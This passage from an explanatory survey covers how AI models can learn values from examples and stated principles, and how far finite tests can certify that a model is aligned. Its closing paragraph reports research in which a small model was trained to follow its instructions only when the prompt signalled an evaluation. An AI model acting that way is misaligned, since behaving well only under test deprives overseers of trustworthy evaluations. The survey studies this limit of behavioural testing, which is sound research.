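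On the survey of countries, the model predicted 71.2% of new answers correctly with real examples and 71.7% with coherent guesses. On the survey of party supporters, it predicted 81.0% and 81.9% correctly. With less coherent guesses, its accuracy was about eight percentage points lower than with coherent ones on both surveys, and on the survey of countries it was no better than with the country's name alone. The model therefore seems to have used the examples together to infer one outlook that would produce them all.

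However, the program judged coherence by a language model's existing predictions. A set of answers could count as coherent because it matched what the model had learned about, say, typical Republicans. So the examples may have helped the model select an outlook it had already learned, which is easier than learning a new one. The test questions also resembled the examples, so the results do not show how far the outlook would extend beyond similar questions.

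In an earlier experiment, telling language models which value mattered more influenced their choices more than showing them examples did. Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, tested 20 models on 1,730 dilemmas between values such as truth and loyalty, or justice and mercy. They either told the model which value to favor or showed it one, five or ten examples of choices that favored that value. But in each set of examples, the choice was always the first action or always the second, so a model that saw only first actions chosen could infer "pick the first action" just as well as "put truth above loyalty".

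The two experiments are compatible because they taught different things. "Truth is more important than loyalty" fits in a sentence and leaves little to infer. Examples had more to add in the experiment by Mahbub and colleagues, because a country's opinions on 180 questions don't fit in a short sentence.

### Principles also need interpretation

A developer who writes down several principles still has to decide what happens when they conflict. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, discusses work by Buyl and colleagues, who sorted the preferences used to train models into three groups: cases where the stated principles supported the same answer, cases where they conflicted, and cases where none of them was decisive. A large share of cases fell into the last two groups. Annotators sometimes disagreed even when all the principles supported the same answer.

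When helpfulness favors one answer and harmlessness the other, the annotator's recorded preference does not show why they chose it. Buyl and colleagues therefore counted how often each principle prevailed when principles conflicted. The counts show an order of priority that may not appear in the official list of principles, and this order differed between datasets and between annotators. A developer who publishes principles without ranking them in effect leaves the ranking to whoever labels the data.

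Developers now combine principles with reasons and examples. According to Caputo, the constitution in Anthropic's early experiments was a set of principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution explains the reasons behind most of its guidance and reserves absolute prohibitions for a few extreme cases. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority and illustrates many of its rules with sample requests and better and worse answers.

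Giving the reason for a rule can help a model extend it to situations that no example covers. A pair of answers can show where the rule stops applying, as long as they differ only in the feature that matters.

### What a trained model carried over

Bell and colleagues also trained a copy of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, on each of their two constitutions. Another model answered 2,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, criticized each answer in light of a randomly chosen principle, and revised it. The researchers then trained Mistral on the revisions.

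Next, the trained Mistral model wrote two answers to each of 4,000 prompts from the same collection, and GPT-4.1 mini picked the answer that better fitted a randomly chosen principle. Another round of training made Mistral more likely to produce answers like the ones picked. Neither constitution appeared in this training, so Mistral had to learn the principles from examples of their application.

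The researchers then gave each trained model 100 prompts from that collection and classified the answers themselves.

| Feature of the answer | Grounded constitution | Preference-only constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduces harm or redirects the user | 75% | 37% |
| Argues against discrimination | 29% | 19% |
| Makes harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |
| Contains discriminatory material | 0% | 6% |

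The preference-only constitution consists of principles about clear, detailed, polite and relevant answers, such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer". In ordinary conversations, a detailed answer is usually also harmless, so the original preferences fitted both "give detail" and "give detail unless it is dangerous". The method extracted the simpler principle. The two principles lead to different answers when someone asks for help with a crime, which is probably why the model trained on the preference-only constitution made harmful suggestions more often.

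These test prompts resembled the training prompts. The researchers also gave both models a quite different test, a multiple-choice test of social stereotypes. The grounded constitution includes a principle about acting "impartially and without bias", but the two models had almost identical bias scores, 0.063 and 0.061, on questions that did not give enough information to answer. The values that appeared in one model's replies to dangerous requests had no visible effect on this test.

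The stereotype test may have been too hard to reveal a difference, since both models answered only about 8% of its questions correctly. The experiment used one small model and a single training run for each constitution, so it cannot show how larger models generalize. Still, it shows that training can change a model's answers to one kind of moral question without measurably changing its answers to another.

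### Choosing examples that discriminate

Suppose Mara wants to teach her clinic's AI assistant how she ranks honesty, care and loyalty. She gives it her verdicts on ten dilemmas that all involve loyalty to a colleague, and she decides against loyalty every time.

| Dilemmas | Honesty, care, loyalty | Care, honesty, loyalty | Mara's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five: tell the truth, or cover for a colleague | truth | truth | truth |
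| Five: help a patient, or keep a promise to a colleague | help | help | help |
| One more: tell a frightened patient the truth, or calm him with a lie | truth | lie | truth |

Two rankings fit the first ten verdicts equally well, and a hundred more dilemmas of the same two kinds would not distinguish them. The eleventh verdict, on the frightened patient, rules out one of them. The eleven verdicts still fit a range of weights, as any finite list of strict verdicts would, so the assistant cannot infer how many frightened patients would justify a lie.

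The same reasoning applies if Mara sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the assistant starts out thinking the two rankings are equally likely, and each of Mara's verdicts matches her true ranking 90% of the time. The first ten verdicts leave the odds at 1 to 1, because they are equally likely under both rankings. The verdict on the frightened patient moves the odds to 9 to 1 for honesty. Another independent verdict of that kind would move them to 81 to 1.

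To find such a case, a developer can list the possible explanations for the verdicts so far and look for a dilemma where they predict different verdicts. For the nonsense message, the verdicts could reflect a preference for detail or for a kind tone. Most pairs in which the kinder answer is also longer won't show which, so the developer could ask an annotator to compare a long, dismissive answer with a short, friendly one.

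Caputo describes a more systematic version from researchers at the University of Washington. They asked legal experts which facts, such as a person's age, would change their view of a case. A language model then wrote variants of the case that differed in those facts. The variants can distinguish only between explanations that somebody has thought of. Nobody will vary the patient's wealth, for example, unless they suspect that the assistant is responding to it.

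A program can also look for informative questions without a list of explanations. Mahbub and colleagues took the three countries where their method had worked worst and found the questions whose answers were hardest for the model to predict from its other guesses. They replaced four of each country's guessed answers with the real ones and had the model revise the rest. The table shows how often the model then predicted new answers correctly with this way of choosing questions and with two others.

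| Country | Least certain questions | Standard active learning | Random questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 76% | 72% | 61% |
| Indonesia | 61% | 54% | 54% |
| Nigeria | 70% | 37% | 42% |

The real answers made the guesses for these countries less coherent but more accurate, so coherence alone was not a reliable guide to their values. The guesses for the other countries in the survey did not change significantly.

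Machine teaching studies how a teacher who knows the answer can convey it with the fewest examples. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to demonstrations of behaviour. Each demonstration rules out some of the reward functions the learner might infer. The teacher wants the smallest set of demonstrations that rules out every reward function except the true one and its equivalents. This is a version of the set cover problem. Finding the smallest set can take too long, but a teacher can get close by repeatedly choosing the demonstration that rules out the most remaining candidates.

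The best kind of example depends on how many the teacher can give. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* tests five demonstrations against five comparisons between courses of action in a small grid world. The demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards more, because each one implies that the demonstrated action was at least as good as every alternative. With unlimited examples, the comparisons narrowed them more, because they can also rank two bad courses of action, while a demonstration shows only the best one.

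### When a finite test can certify agreement

After training the assistant, Mara will want to check whether it shares her values. This can be easier than finding out exactly what its values are. Suppose every dilemma at the clinic sets one lie against the comfort of some number of patients, and Mara would lie to comfort three patients but not two. She asks the assistant about both cases. If it adds up fixed weights and agrees with her both times, it gives a lie the same weight as the comfort of somewhere between two and three patients. It will then agree with her about any other number of patients. Mara still won't know whether the exact figure is 2.1 or 2.9, but the difference doesn't affect any dilemma of this kind. It would matter in a dilemma that set two lies against the comfort of five patients.

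Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, turn this idea into a general test for an agent whose actions affect later situations. They count an agent as aligned if every policy that is best by its own reward function is also best by the human's. Both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features, and the agent's weights are w′. For every situation s, every action a that is best for the human and every action b that is not, the test requires

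w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0.

Here Φ(s, a) is the total of each feature, with later amounts discounted, from taking action a in state s and then following the human's best policy. An agent whose weights satisfy all these inequalities is aligned. Many of the inequalities follow from others, so the test can leave them out.

In one example, an agent crosses a grid of white cells to reach a goal while avoiding water. The human's rewards are 50 for the goal, −1 for each white cell and −50 for water. Two questions are enough to certify any agent that meets the assumptions. One checks that the agent prefers finishing at the goal to crossing more white cells, and the other checks that it prefers crossing white cells to crossing water.

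The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The agent must choose whatever maximizes its reward, and its reward must be a weighted sum of features that the tester knows. If Mara's assistant also cares whether a patient might sue, it could pass both of her questions and still disagree with her about a patient who has a lawyer. The agent's answers must also reflect the values it acts on.

Watching an agent's actions is not enough for an exact certificate of its values, because an agent that takes the right action once might take a different one next time. Brown and colleagues therefore also studied approximate tests. In a driving simulation, they inferred a person's values from their preferences between routes, then used those values to build a test. With simulated people, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one needed only six questions. In a small pilot with real people's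 preferences, the test was 72% accurate.

Brown and colleagues also prove that two test environments can be enough to certify an agent, within a chosen margin of error, across infinitely many environments. The environments can differ in their actions and in how situations lead to one another, but they must have the same situations and human reward function. The tester must be able to build any test environment and see everything the agent would do in every situation in it. Nobody could collect such a complete record for a language model.

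*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a result by Agarwal that a finite number of observations cannot generally certify that a system has an alignment property if there is no limit on the inputs it may receive. It adds that particular properties of restricted systems may still be easy to check, as in the grid.

A test can also fail if the agent recognizes that it is being tested. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) trained a small Llama model to follow its instructions when the prompt clearly signalled an evaluation, and to behave differently when an equivalent prompt lacked that signal.
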